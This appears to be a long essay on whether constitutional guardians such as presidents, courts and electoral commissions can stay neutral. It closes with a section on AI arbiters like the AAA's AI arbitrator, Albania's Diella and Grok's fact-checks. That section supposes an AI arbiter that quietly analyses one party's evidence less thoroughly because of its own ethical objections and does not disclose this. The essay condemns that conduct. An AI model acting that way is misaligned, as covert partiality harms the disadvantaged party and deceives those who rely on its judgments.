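Kelsen doubted that a politician elected with the parties' help would be neutral, and some of his readers think election makes neutrality impossible. Political scientists have since tested related ideas, but most have measured activism, meaning how often presidents use their discretionary powers. An active president may still be neutral, since Constant expected his king to dismiss ministers and refuse laws. A better sign of partisanship is a president who uses his powers more against opponents than against allies.

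Margit Tavits combined statistics with case studies in *Presidents with Prime Ministers* (2009) and found that directly elected presidents interfered in government no more than those elected by parliaments. Their activity depended on opportunity, and they became active when the legislature was fragmented, or when the government lacked a stable majority or came from the opposing political camp. Tavits also found, according to Abedi's (2009) review, that the president's party gains six percentage points on average in parliamentary elections. Parties therefore have reason to fight over even a ceremonial presidency, however the president is elected. Abedi's main criticism is that France doesn't fit, because French presidents are most active when their own side governs and step back during "cohabitation", when the prime minister comes from the other side. Tavits analysed France together with countries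 like Germany and Iceland, so her averages may hide two different patterns.

Philipp Köker reached the opposite conclusion about elections in his thesis, *Veto et Peto* (2015). He collected data on the vetoes, court referrals and bills of presidents in nine Central and East European democracies from 1990 to 2010. He also picked 12 pairings of a president and a cabinet in Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, and did 65 interviews with advisers, politicians and experts. Directly elected presidents vetoed significantly more laws. Presidents also vetoed more when the government came from the other camp or had few seats. A neutral president's vetoes shouldn't depend on whether his allies are in office, so the extra vetoes against opponents are fairly good evidence of partisanship, though opponents may also pass more laws that a president honestly thinks are bad.

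The interviews suggest why elections mattered. Köker (2016), summarizing the thesis in *Presidential Activism in Central and Eastern Europe*, writes that a popular mandate gave presidents more freedom and, because they wanted re-election, a reason to be seen using it. Presidents chosen by parliament knew they depended on it and held back. Constant had a similar worry in 1815 about a head of state who has to ask for his post. The results for court referrals and presidential bills were much weaker, partly because presidents rarely use those powers.

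Czechia changed how it elects its president, which allows a comparison within one country. Parliament elected Václav Havel and Václav Klaus. Miloš Zeman, who took office in 2013, was the first president elected by the voters, with nearly the same powers. Kopeček (2023), in *Opportunities and Limits of Presidential Activism*, found that Zeman vetoed fewer laws than either predecessor but intervened much more in forming governments. In 2013 he installed a cabinet of officials and experts without the agreement of the parties in parliament. After the 2017 election he insisted on Andrej Babiš as prime minister, and Babiš governed for about six months without the chamber's confidence. Babiš's party had backed Zeman's re-election instead of running its own candidate, and Zeman vetoed no laws while Babiš was prime minister.

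Zeman had less need of the veto because he was helping to choose the government, so counting vetoes makes him look more restrained than he was. As Kopeček says, one directly elected president isn't enough to show that direct election caused the change, and Zeman's personality probably had a lot to do with it. When a united majority formed under Petr Fiala in 2021, Zeman tried to block its choice of foreign minister, but gave way after Fiala threatened to go to the constitutional court.

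Other researchers have used ministers without a party as a sign of a president's influence. Amorim Neto and Strøm (2006), in *Breaking the Parliamentary Chain of Delegation*, modelled the cabinet as a bargain in which the prime minister proposes names and the president can refuse them. They tested the model on 134 cabinets from the 1990s in 24 European countries, half of which had popularly elected presidents. As they expected, non-party ministers were more common where presidents had more power and where the prime minister's electoral prospects were worse. Köker found, however, that non-party ministers often got their posts without the president's involvement, and that presidents worked hard to place members of their own party, so the pattern doesn't show that presidents lift cabinets above the parties. Even a cabinet of experts can be the president's own, as Zeman's was in 2013.

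### Who gains from an early election?

The most direct evidence on partisanship concerns dissolution, the power Constant valued because it lets the voters decide. *Presidents, Assembly Dissolution and the Electoral Performance of Prime Ministers* covers 190 elections in 18 European republics between 1945 and June 2013. It scores presidents' power over dissolution from 0 (Slovenia) to 10 (Finland under its 1919 constitution) and counts presidents with 5 or more as strong. Under strong presidents, the prime minister's party won an average of 36.7 percent of the vote when the president's party was in the government and 27.8 percent when it wasn't.

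Part of that gap exists because big parties tend to win both offices. After the researchers adjusted for the party's previous result, economic growth and several other factors, the advantage was still about 5 points. Under weak presidents it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no advantage from direct election by itself.

In *Presidential Influence on Parliamentary Election Timing*, a companion study of almost the same elections, Morgan-Jones and Schleiter found that 44 percent of elections under strong presidents came early, against 27 percent under weak ones. Before the early elections under strong presidents, the economy had been growing by 2.6 percent a year if the president's party was in government and by 1.7 percent if it wasn't. That difference could be due to chance, and there were too few early elections to control for other factors. They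 give the example of Portugal in 2004, where President Jorge Sampaio, a Socialist, dissolved parliament a year ahead of schedule when the centre-right government was unpopular and the Socialists had a popular new leader. The Socialists won an absolute majority.

Neither study can establish presidents' motives. Some presidents may choose an election date to benefit their party, while others may just sign whatever an allied prime minister asks for. The figures would look much the same in both cases, and the effect on the election result is the same.

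Both studies leave out monarchies, because no European monarch since 1945 could dissolve an elected parliament at their own discretion without breaking a settled norm. The prime minister usually decides, and the monarch signs. In 2019 Boris Johnson advised Elizabeth II to suspend the British parliament for five weeks, shortly before the country was due to leave the European Union. She stayed out of the conflict by doing what one side asked, and the Supreme Court protected parliament by ruling unanimously that the advice had been unlawful and the suspension void.

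So nobody can compare presidents who use these powers with unelected heads of state who use them, and the strong claim that election makes neutrality impossible remains untested. The evidence supports Kelsen's more modest doubt about party ties. Presidents with such ties and strong powers seem to help their political allies, and who elected them matters less, at least outside Köker's study of vetoes. Austria is one exception. Its voters have elected the president since 1951, and he can dismiss the government and dissolve parliament, but no president has dissolved it since the Second World War.

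### Recent disputes

On 9 June 2024 President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the French National Assembly, an hour after the far-right National Rally had won the European election in France. In the election that followed, his camp lost about a third of its seats. An alliance of left-wing parties came first but fell more than 100 seats short of a majority. It proposed a civil servant, Lucie Castets, as prime minister. Macron refused, saying that the other parties would vote her out at once. In September he appointed Michel Barnier, a conservative whose party had fewer than 50 of the 577 seats. Barnier's cabinet included many of Macron's allies.

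Macron's forecast that the Assembly would reject Castets was plausible, but an arbiter could have left that decision to the Assembly. The left and the National Rally voted Barnier out after three months, making him the first prime minister since Pompidou to fall to a no-confidence motion. François Bayrou, a centrist ally of Macron, lost a confidence vote by 364 to 194 in September 2025. Sébastien Lecornu, another ally, resigned after four weeks, returned four days later, and survived in October by promising to suspend Macron's pension reform. The left's attempt to remove Macron from office never reached a vote of the full Assembly. In effect, Macron still chose the prime ministers but lost much of his control over what their governments could do.

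Austria faced a similar choice that autumn and handled it differently. The far-right Freedom Party came first in the September 2024 election with 29 percent of the vote. President Alexander Van der Bellen, a former leader of the Greens, first asked the conservative chancellor, Karl Nehammer, to form a government, because no other party would govern under the Freedom Party's leader, Herbert Kickl. Kickl's supporters called this a breach of custom. When Nehammer's talks failed in January 2025, Van der Bellen asked Kickl to try, despite his openly stated misgivings. Kickl failed too, and three centrist parties formed a government in March. Because Kickl had been given a chance, the Freedom Party couldn't blame the president for the outcome.

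Letting a candidate try to form a government can also be a partisan favour. After the Polish election of October 2023, President Andrzej Duda, a former member of the Law and Justice party, let its outgoing prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, try first, although three opposition parties together had a majority and had agreed on Donald Tusk. Morawiecki lost the confidence vote in December, and his attempt delayed Tusk by several weeks.

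Tusk has since had to govern without the three-fifths majority of voting deputies needed to override a presidential veto. In March 2024 Duda vetoed a law letting girls of 15 and over buy the morning-after pill without a prescription, and the government got round him by allowing pharmacists to prescribe it. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, won the presidency in June 2025 and vetoed more than a dozen bills before the end of that year. One would have extended support for Ukrainian refugees, but he objected to paying child benefit to those without jobs, and in September he signed a version that tied the benefit to work.

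In that case Nawrocki, who can also propose laws, got a policy by using a power that can only block things. Constant's distinction between preventing and governing is hard to maintain when a president bargains this way. Nawrocki's defenders can answer that the voters elected him knowing his views and that he owes Tusk nothing. This is a good democratic argument, but it implies that he was never meant to be neutral.

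Portugal's president, Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, once led the centre-right Social Democrats. When the Socialist prime minister António Costa resigned over a corruption investigation in November 2023, the Socialists still had an absolute majority and proposed Mário Centeno, the central bank governor, to replace him. Rebelo de Sousa called an election instead. His old party's alliance narrowly won it in March 2024 and formed a minority government. He dissolved parliament again in March 2025, after his old party's government lost a confidence vote.

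In Italy the governing parties have tried to narrow the president's role by constitutional amendment. In June 2024 the Senate passed a bill under which voters would elect the prime minister directly, leaving the president little choice about whom to appoint. Giorgia Meloni's government presented it as a way to stop presidents and parties from forming cabinets nobody had voted for. The bill still needed the other chamber's approval and probably a referendum. In November 2025 a newspaper reported that one of President Mattarella's advisers had talked at a private dinner about how to keep Meloni from winning the next election. A leader of her party demanded a denial, and the president's office replied that the accusation bordered on the ridiculous. Meloni met Mattarella the next day, and her party declared the matter closed.

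## Can any guardian with real power stay above the conflicts it settles?

The general argument against neutral guardians is that the power they need gives each side a reason to try to control them. An arbiter can settle a serious conflict only with some power over both sides, so each side has a reason to put its own person in the post, or to win over or frighten whoever already holds it. The guardian also has interests and opinions like everyone else, and will sooner or later take a side. A higher guardian appointed to oversee the first would have the same problem.

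Most of this is true, but the conclusion is too strong. A side may try to capture the guardian and fail, and a constitution can make such attempts more likely to fail. The argument also treats partiality as one thing, but partiality has at least four sources, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Where partiality comes from

Guardians may have a stake in the conflicts they settle. The French Directors of 1797 were judging a threat to their own power. In 1868, Pedro II had a policy at stake, since he wanted to win the war with Paraguay on his own terms. A court has a stake whenever a case concerns its own powers.

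Guardians may also depend on whoever selects or can remove them, and that dependence can sway even a person who doesn't care who wins. Judges who need public approval are dependent too, on the public rather than on politicians. Bassok, in *The Schmitelsen Court*, argues that the supreme courts of the United States and Israel and the European Court of Human Rights have come to rest their authority on public support, as Schmitt's president did, and no longer on the legal expertise Kelsen expected them to rely on.

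Discretion is a separate problem because it can let a guardian's own politics affect its decisions without any outside pressure. Brazil's emperor could dissolve the Chamber when the salvation of the state required it. Two honest emperors with no favourites could easily have disagreed about when it did, because their politics would have shaped how they read that condition. The parties know this, so they fight over appointments even when nobody doubts the candidates' honesty.

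The last source is the unequal effect of any decision, which remains even when the guardian has no choice. In Spain, if no candidate for prime minister wins the confidence of the lower house within two months of the first vote, the constitution obliges the king to dissolve parliament. This happened in 2016 and 2019. In the April 2019 election, the liberal party Ciudadanos won 57 seats and the far-right Vox won 24. In the repeat election that November, they won 10 and 52. Nobody could blame King Felipe VI for the dissolution, but it hurt Ciudadanos and helped Vox. Waiting longer would also have helped some parties at the expense of others.

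Nobody can be neutral in the effects of what they do or decline to do, so it makes little sense to demand it. But a guardian's stakes, dependence and discretion come in degrees, and institutions can limit all three.

### What neutrality is worth to the guardian

An example with invented numbers shows how far self-interest can keep a guardian neutral. Suppose that holding a neutral office is worth 1 a year to the guardian, in salary, honour and satisfaction together, and that each later year counts 0.95 times as much as the year before. Taking sides brings a one-time gain but forfeits the office at once, including the current year. With *n* years left, the office is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on for *n* terms, or 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

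| Guardian's position | Value of the office | Offered a gain of 8 | Offered a gain of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | 20 | Stays neutral | Takes sides |
| Start of a single seven-year term | About 6 | Takes sides | Takes sides |
| Last year of a term | 1 | Takes sides | Takes sides |

With these numbers, a gain of 8 tempts anyone with fewer than ten years left. Judges of Germany's constitutional court serve a single term of twelve years, so in the example they would resist for three years and give in from the fourth. Long tenure helps, but any fixed term eventually leaves a judge with few enough years to be tempted.

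Letting guardians stand again would give them more reason to stay neutral only if neutrality helps them win the next term. Suppose a neutral guardian has an even chance of another seven years at the end of each term. The office is then worth about 9 at the start of a term instead of 6, and about 5 in the last year instead of 1. But if the people who decide on the next term would rather have an ally, re-election becomes part of the reward for taking sides.

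No length of tenure protects against a gain of 25, because the office is never worth more than 20. The only remedy is to limit what the guardian can do for a party. Someone who can postpone elections indefinitely can do far more for a party than someone who can only bring them forward, and the party will offer more money, posts or applause in return.

The argument so far assumes that a guardian can be removed for partiality. If nobody can remove the guardian, there is no penalty, and any gain is enough to make partiality tempting. Constant's inviolable king has the most valuable office and no lawful way to lose it. He can still lose it unlawfully, as Charles X did in 1830, but a revolution punishes only gross partiality. The penalty is also weaker when removal is uncertain. If a guardian with no end date has a one-in-four chance of losing the office for partiality, the expected loss falls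 from 20 to 5, and a gain of 8 is tempting again.

A guardian also has least to lose by taking sides when the constitution is close to collapse, which is when it most needs an impartial guardian. If the constitution has a one-in-five chance each year of collapsing and taking the office with it, an office with no end date is worth only about four years of holding it. Hindenburg was 85 when he appointed Hitler, in a republic whose survival many people doubted, so he can't have given much weight to losing a long and honoured future in office.

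The example leaves out conscience, because for some people taking sides would be a loss whatever they gained by it. It also covers only stakes and dependence. A guardian whom nobody could bribe may still read a vague constitutional article as others of the same class and party do.

### The regress of guardians

In the example, somebody has to notice the partiality and take the office away. That person has power over the guardian, and may be partial too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for work on designing rules that self-interested people will follow, devoted his lecture to this problem. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007) contrasts two ancient views. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The Roman satirist Juvenal thought it useless to put wives under guard, because nobody could trust the guards.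 If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another, and Hurwicz remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

Economists sometimes answer that good rules enforce themselves by creating a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. Hurwicz objected that this calculation usually includes only legal moves. People can also break the law, and a rule holds only if breaking it leaves them worse off than obeying it. Under the French constitution of 1795, for example, the Directors had no legal way to end the deadlock in their favour, so they sent in troops.

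Hurwicz saw several ways to stop the regress, one of them purely physical. A device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit needs no guard. Spain's two-month deadline is as close to this as constitutional law can get, though someone still has to sign the dissolution.

Another way out is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This removes the need to keep adding guards on top, as Carthage did with its tribunals in Constant's account. Italy has a similar arrangement. Parliament can impeach the president before the Constitutional Court, and the president, parliament and the senior judges each appoint a third of that court. Hurwicz made the circle work by assuming that watching succeeds. But the three guards can agree to divide the treasure, or one party can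 come to hold every position. In Poland after 2015, Law and Justice held the presidency and a parliamentary majority, and used them to fill the constitutional court.

Voters can also check the officials who supervise the guards. An official who sees a corrupt predecessor voted out has a selfish reason to behave. This check requires free elections, which imperial Brazil did not have. It works better against corruption than against partiality, because corruption hurts almost everyone, while a partial guardian may favor the majority.

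Hurwicz also believed in what he called intervenors, people in authority who sympathise with the rules and can make others keep them. He thought they existed but were rare, and that well-run societies try to choose their judges from among them. South Africa's Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, shows how much can depend on who is chosen. Each holder serves a single seven-year term, the arrangement that did badly in the example. Thuli Madonsela found in 2014 that President Jacob Zuma had benefited improperly from state spending on his private house, and in the last days of her term, in October 2016, she finished another report, on his friends' influence over the state. Her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, served under the same rules. Parliament removed her for misconduct and incompetence in September 2023, but her term would have ended about a month later anyway, so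 the penalty came too late to matter much.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model the regress formally in *Sustaining Cooperation*. Ordinary members of a group choose how much to contribute to the common good, and specialised enforcers can punish those who contribute too little. Enforcers lose something by punishing, but they do it because they share in what the others contribute, and everyone will stop contributing if an enforcer fails to punish an offender. The most an enforcer will give up to punish someone is therefore the value of all future cooperation. With the discount factor of 0.95 used above, that is 19 times the benefit of a single period.

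When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is for enforcers to punish an offender once, as hard as they can, while everyone else carries on as before. If the whole group also withdrew its cooperation after each offence, that would shrink the future benefits that make enforcers willing to act. In an extended version with several levels of enforcers, each level answers to the one above, and the top level answers to the community.

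The model mainly concerns enforcers who are lazy or afraid. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat would stop enforcers from abusing their power, provided that abuse is as easy to observe as a failure to punish. An arbiter's abuse is often harder to observe. Everybody can see that a thief has gone free, but when a president dissolves parliament, half the country may think he has done his duty. Those who gained won't want to stop cooperating, and those who lost will suspect bias even where there was none. If people withdrew their trust after every disputed decision, they would bring down good guardians along with bad ones.

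### When a biased go-between does better

Neutrality isn't always what the parties need. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, modelled a mediator who has no power except information. One side holds something the other wants and must decide how much to concede. It doesn't know how costly a war would be for its opponent, so it doesn't know whether the opponent would fight. The mediator has some evidence about this and can share it.

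A mediator who cares only about preventing war will always warn that the opponent means to fight, because the warning lowers the listener's demands. The listener therefore learns nothing from it. A mediator who partly shares the listener's aims would say so if the opponent were weak, so the listener has reason to believe that mediator's warning. If the bias is too strong, though, the mediator will encourage big demands even against a determined opponent. In Kydd's model, the more a mediator dislikes war, the more bias they need to be credible.

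Kydd's cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. This was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milošević that a NATO invasion was likely, and Milošević gave way. Kydd thinks Milošević believed the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for more than two months, which may explain his decision better than the source of the warning does. Kydd also cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which the challenging side did worse when it was allied with the mediator, as his argument predicts.

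This is a problem for Schmitt's president, who is supposed to settle quarrels by quiet persuasion. If everyone knows that he values unity above all, they also know he has a reason to tell Bavaria that Berlin won't yield and Berlin that Bavaria won't. In Kydd's model, an "unbiased" mediator still has a stake in peace, which gives her a reason to lie that she wouldn't have if she didn't care whether war came.

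Kydd allows that a reputation for honesty might make an impartial mediator credible, but he notes that lies would be hard to detect, because if a low demand prevents a war, nobody finds out whether a higher one would have caused it. He also thinks the parties might believe a neutral expert about facts that neither of them knows, such as how an agreement would work in practice. His result applies to advice, and a judge or president who can impose a settlement doesn't need the parties to believe a claim about who would fight.

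### Smaller powers and more guardians

Constant would let the guardian only stop or remove others, which gives it less to bargain with and less to decide. The remaining power is still politically useful, since Polish presidents have bargained with vetoes and early elections seem to help the allies of strong presidents.

A related answer is to choose a guardian with nothing to gain from either side winning. Constant's version of this was the king's interest in balance. Legislators can't be trusted to draw their own districts, or ministers to investigate their own corruption. Tushnet (2020), in *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, argues that a particular type of conflict of interest justifies giving such tasks to separate bodies, which scholars have begun to call a fourth branch of government. The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan calls many of them guarantor institutions, each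 of which protects a particular constitutional promise that powerful people have the means and motive to break. Electoral commissions are the most familiar example, and auditors and anti-corruption agencies are others. Langford, Schiel and Wilson (2022), in *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*, point out that governments commonly set up electoral commissions to make elections more legitimate.

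Spreading guardianship among many people makes each office less valuable to capture. Suppose a party has 25 to spend on bribing a board of nine. It needs five members and can offer each of them 5, which is less than the 20 that an office with no end date is worth, and slightly less than the 6 that an office is worth at the start of a seven-year term. This calculation applies only to gains that have to be divided, like money. If the members' gain is the joy of seeing their own party win, all nine can enjoy it in full. The only protection against convictions is a board whose members hold different ones, as Kelsen intended when he proposed giving rival parties seats on his court.

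Whether such bodies work depends heavily on who picks their members. In *The New Fourth Branch*, Tushnet describes Malaysia, where one alliance ruled from independence in 1957 until 2018 and controlled the commission that drew the districts and ran the elections. In 2013 the alliance won 133 of the 222 seats although its main opponents won more votes. It lost in 2018 despite controlling the commission, because the swing against it was too large.

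India's Supreme Court ruled in March 2023 that the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose the election commissioners together until parliament passed a law on the matter. The law parliament passed in December replaced the chief justice with a minister named by the prime minister, which gives the government two of the three votes. A few weeks before it passed, the lawyer Bhatia (2023) had written in *The Indian Constitution through the Lens of Power* that the Indian constitution drifts towards executive power at the expense of its guarantor institutions.

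Formal independence can still be useful. In *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?*, James, Loeber and colleagues (2019) found in international research that it matters for well-run elections, though they also stress money and working conditions for staff. Tushnet is more sceptical, and concludes from case studies that fourth-branch bodies sometimes undermine the democracy they exist to protect.

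In all these cases, a guardian needs protection from the people it watches, but somebody must also be able to dismiss it. *Institutions Protecting Democracy* (Tushnet, 2018) uses an anti-corruption inquiry in South Africa to argue that guardians must combine independence from other political actors with some accountability to them. No formula sets the right balance. One sensible approach is to require votes from both government and opposition for a dismissal. This makes it hard to punish a guardian merely for ruling against the majority, but it also protects a guardian whose bias suits either side.

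The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon gives independent bodies a more ambitious defence in *Democratic Legitimacy*. He argues that winning an election no longer gives a government all the authority it needs, because a majority is only part of the people. An authority that no party can make its own has a different kind of legitimacy. A law can make an institution independent, but the institution has to keep showing through its actions that it is impartial. This seems to explain why people accept a good electoral commission that they never voted for. It is less helpful in a bitter conflict, where the two sides disagree about whether the latest decision was impartial and so dispute the institution's authority as well.

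### Is public opinion enough?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that people expect too much from legal guardians. According to Vinx, who discusses their work as a revival of Schmitt, they argue that in a crisis legal checks on the president always come too late, while strict rules made beforehand could prevent an effective response. In their view, the constitution therefore changes when presidents act and set precedents, and rival leaders decide whether to resist. The public does not initiate these changes, but it decides in the end how far a president can go.

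On this view the regress stops with public opinion, and nobody needs a neutral guardian. The Prussian case of 1932 gives the argument some weight, because the court could not restrain the Reich government or count on anyone to enforce a stronger ruling. The argument also has some support in the fact that a president who needs voters can lose them.

But American presidents and legislators rarely suffer much for unconstitutional acts in a cause their constituents support, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote in the New Rambler Review. He gives the example of flag-burning, where few politicians cite constitutional protection as a reason to oppose a ban. Voters' restraint on a president also weakens in the second term, because the constitution forbids a third.

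Vinx objects that even Schmitt wanted to confine dictatorship to openly declared emergencies, while Posner and Vermeule accept the emergency as normal. This is generous to Schmitt, who was defending routine government by decree in 1931. Vinx's better objection is that an executive restrained only by the need for majority support can violate an unpopular minority's rights without consequence. Posner and Vermeule could reply that courts which depend on public approval won't protect such a minority for long either. But Vinx is objecting, as he does to Schmitt's guardian, to living under the threat of such violations, even if the government seldom commits them. If the threat keeps people quiet, the public opinion that Posner and Vermeule rely on will form without those who had most reason to object.

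## Can an AI system be an impartial arbiter?

Human guardians go wrong partly because they have something to gain or lose, such as another term or a party's victory. An AI system has no career, so in one respect it looks like a better candidate for the role than Constant's king. By late 2026 several organisations had given AI systems some of an arbiter's work, but less of an arbiter's power than the announcements suggested.

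### What have AI systems been allowed to decide?

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, began offering an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure. Both parties must agree to use the system. They submit their documents and confirm that it has summarised them correctly. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues the award, so a person can overrule the system in every case. The AAA can also change the system, which it trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*. The parties don't see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator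 rewrote it or signed it unchanged. In March 2026 the system had not yet produced its first award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Albania went further in name when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot on the government's website for public services, as a minister in September 2025. Diella was going to award all public tenders, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). Legally, it holds no office. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains, and the decree on the new cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes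 a procedure in which a human procurement expert reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage before they become official.

By November 2026 the plan was more modest. According to the Albanian news site Albeu (*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026), Rama presented a new procurement system in which AI analyses risks and prepares paperwork, while Diella manages a virtual file on each company so that bidders no longer have to collect documents.

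Diella's behaviour depends on Rama's government and on the state agency that built it. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), they had charged its director and deputy director by August 2026 but had not indicted anyone, and the tenders in question do not include Diella's development. Even if every accusation turns out to be false, the system's impartiality depends on officials who handle the kind of contracts it is meant to watch.

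Chatbots have no official role, but people use them to settle many disputes. On the social network X, users reply to a post to ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the post is true, and Grok usually answers in public within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected a random tenth of the requests that used a few common phrases in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies nearly half a million in two months. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent true.

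Nobody has the authority to overrule those verdicts, though xAI can change Grok at any time. Users can ignore them or try to attach a Community Note, a short comment that X displays under a misleading post if enough volunteer raters approve. But X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate, and only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts carried a visible note.

### Does the system have anything at stake?

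A system without a salary or a party can still favour one side. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models used as graders tend to favour their own output. A model that misses a flaw while writing a report will probably miss it again when comparing reports, so this bias needn't involve anything like self-interest. It can still matter as much in an arbiter as greed. If one company drafts its claim with the same model that will assess it, and the other has a lawyer draft its own, the first may have an undeclared advantage.

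A system could also have something closer to a motive. Suppose its training gave it ethical objections to the arms trade, and it has to decide a contract dispute involving an arms maker. It might analyse the arms maker's evidence less thoroughly than the other side's and not disclose this.

An AI arbiter that can't hear a case fairly should openly refuse it, as courts expect judges to do. Quietly putting less effort into one side's arguments would be much worse, because the losing side would see only a judgment in which its case looked weak.

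### Who chooses the system and who can retrain it?

An AI arbiter depends more on its makers than a judge does on whoever appointed them. A president can pick a sympathetic judge but can't alter the judge's views afterwards. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Two months later, after another update, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. Users noticed both episodes quickly because they were crude. A change that biased only the close cases would be much harder to spot.

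Such a change to the model also affects every case at once. Someone trying to bribe a board of nine people has to win over five of them, but if the board is nine copies of one model, whoever controls the model controls all nine votes.

When people choose their own arbiters, they may choose by party. Wack and Warren cite research by Renault and colleagues, who found that users who asked Grok to check facts leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity, another chatbot, leaned Democratic. In Constant's account of Rome, too, each side had its own protectors. Ordinary fact-checks work surprisingly well across party lines, but *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) warns that partisan preferences may influence corrections from chatbots.

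The stronger party may also choose the arbitrator for both. The AAA's rule that both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator works well between two building firms. But the AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, and the parties can agree to it in advance. An employer could therefore write it into a standard contract that a job applicant can only accept or refuse.

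Governments also choose AI systems. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order defines neutrality as not favouring ideological dogmas, and its example is diversity, equity and inclusion, policies that Trump had campaigned against. It gives no example from his own side. One party to the conflict therefore defined neutrality, and a supplier that loses its contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for the model's removal.

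The order's defenders can say the government has to choose its software by some standard, and that an elected president is entitled to set it. The order also applies only to federal purchases, and companies can satisfy part of it by disclosing a model's instructions and test results. This is a fair defence of a purchasing policy, but the order is a weak guarantee of impartiality because the next president can write a different definition, and a company that wants contracts under both presidents will have reason to retrain its model after the election.

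### The argument that neutrality is impossible

If Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) are right in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a better definition would not have solved the problem. They argue that every answer to a political question takes a position, including the moderate answer between left and right. The ideal of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance, and saying nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can confirm that a decision was neutral either, because its consequences are uncertain and the decider's intentions are hidden. Language models add technical difficulties. They learn from biased text and the judgments of biased people, and their answers vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased reply.

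The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to get closer to it.

| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users may not learn things they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | A fact, such as the current budget share for schools, can look like a recommendation |
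| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and weak views can look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer may still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats similar questions alike, whoever asks and whichever side they concern | It can't tailor its answers |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | Users hear what they already believe |
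| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be influenced by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers, and most models in early 2025 leaned liberal |

Half of the approaches on this list would not help an arbiter. Refusing, avoiding the question and setting out every view all leave the dispute unsettled, and mirroring each user would mean ruling in favour of both parties. The others resemble what courts already do. Judges publish their reasons, and Kelsen wanted rival parties to have seats on his constitutional court, which is a small-scale form of neutrality through diversity.

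Uniform neutrality comes closest to what people ask of a judge. Fisher and colleagues define it as *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), meaning that the system *M* should give roughly the same output to a question *x* whether the accompanying background information is *K* or *L*. For an arbiter, *K* and *L* would describe the parties, and the decision should stay the same when only their names or politics change.

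This also limits the impossibility argument. If a contract says that payment is due in thirty days, an arbiter can enforce it without finding the neutral point between left and right. Any decision hurts one side, but both accepted the rule beforehand. The argument is much stronger when the rule is a vague constitutional article, because the arbiter then has to supply part of the rule.

Fisher and colleagues also tested four models released in 2024 or early 2025. When asked for political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3 percent of its answers. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without acknowledging it in about 21 percent, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8 percent. Even on questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 69 percent of its answers. A human rights court couldn't work that way,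 because its job is to side with those rights.

The test has weak points. GPT-4o sorted the answers, including its own, into categories, and a human check of a small sample reached only 75 percent agreement. The results also show how often a model took a side but not which side, and all four models are now old.

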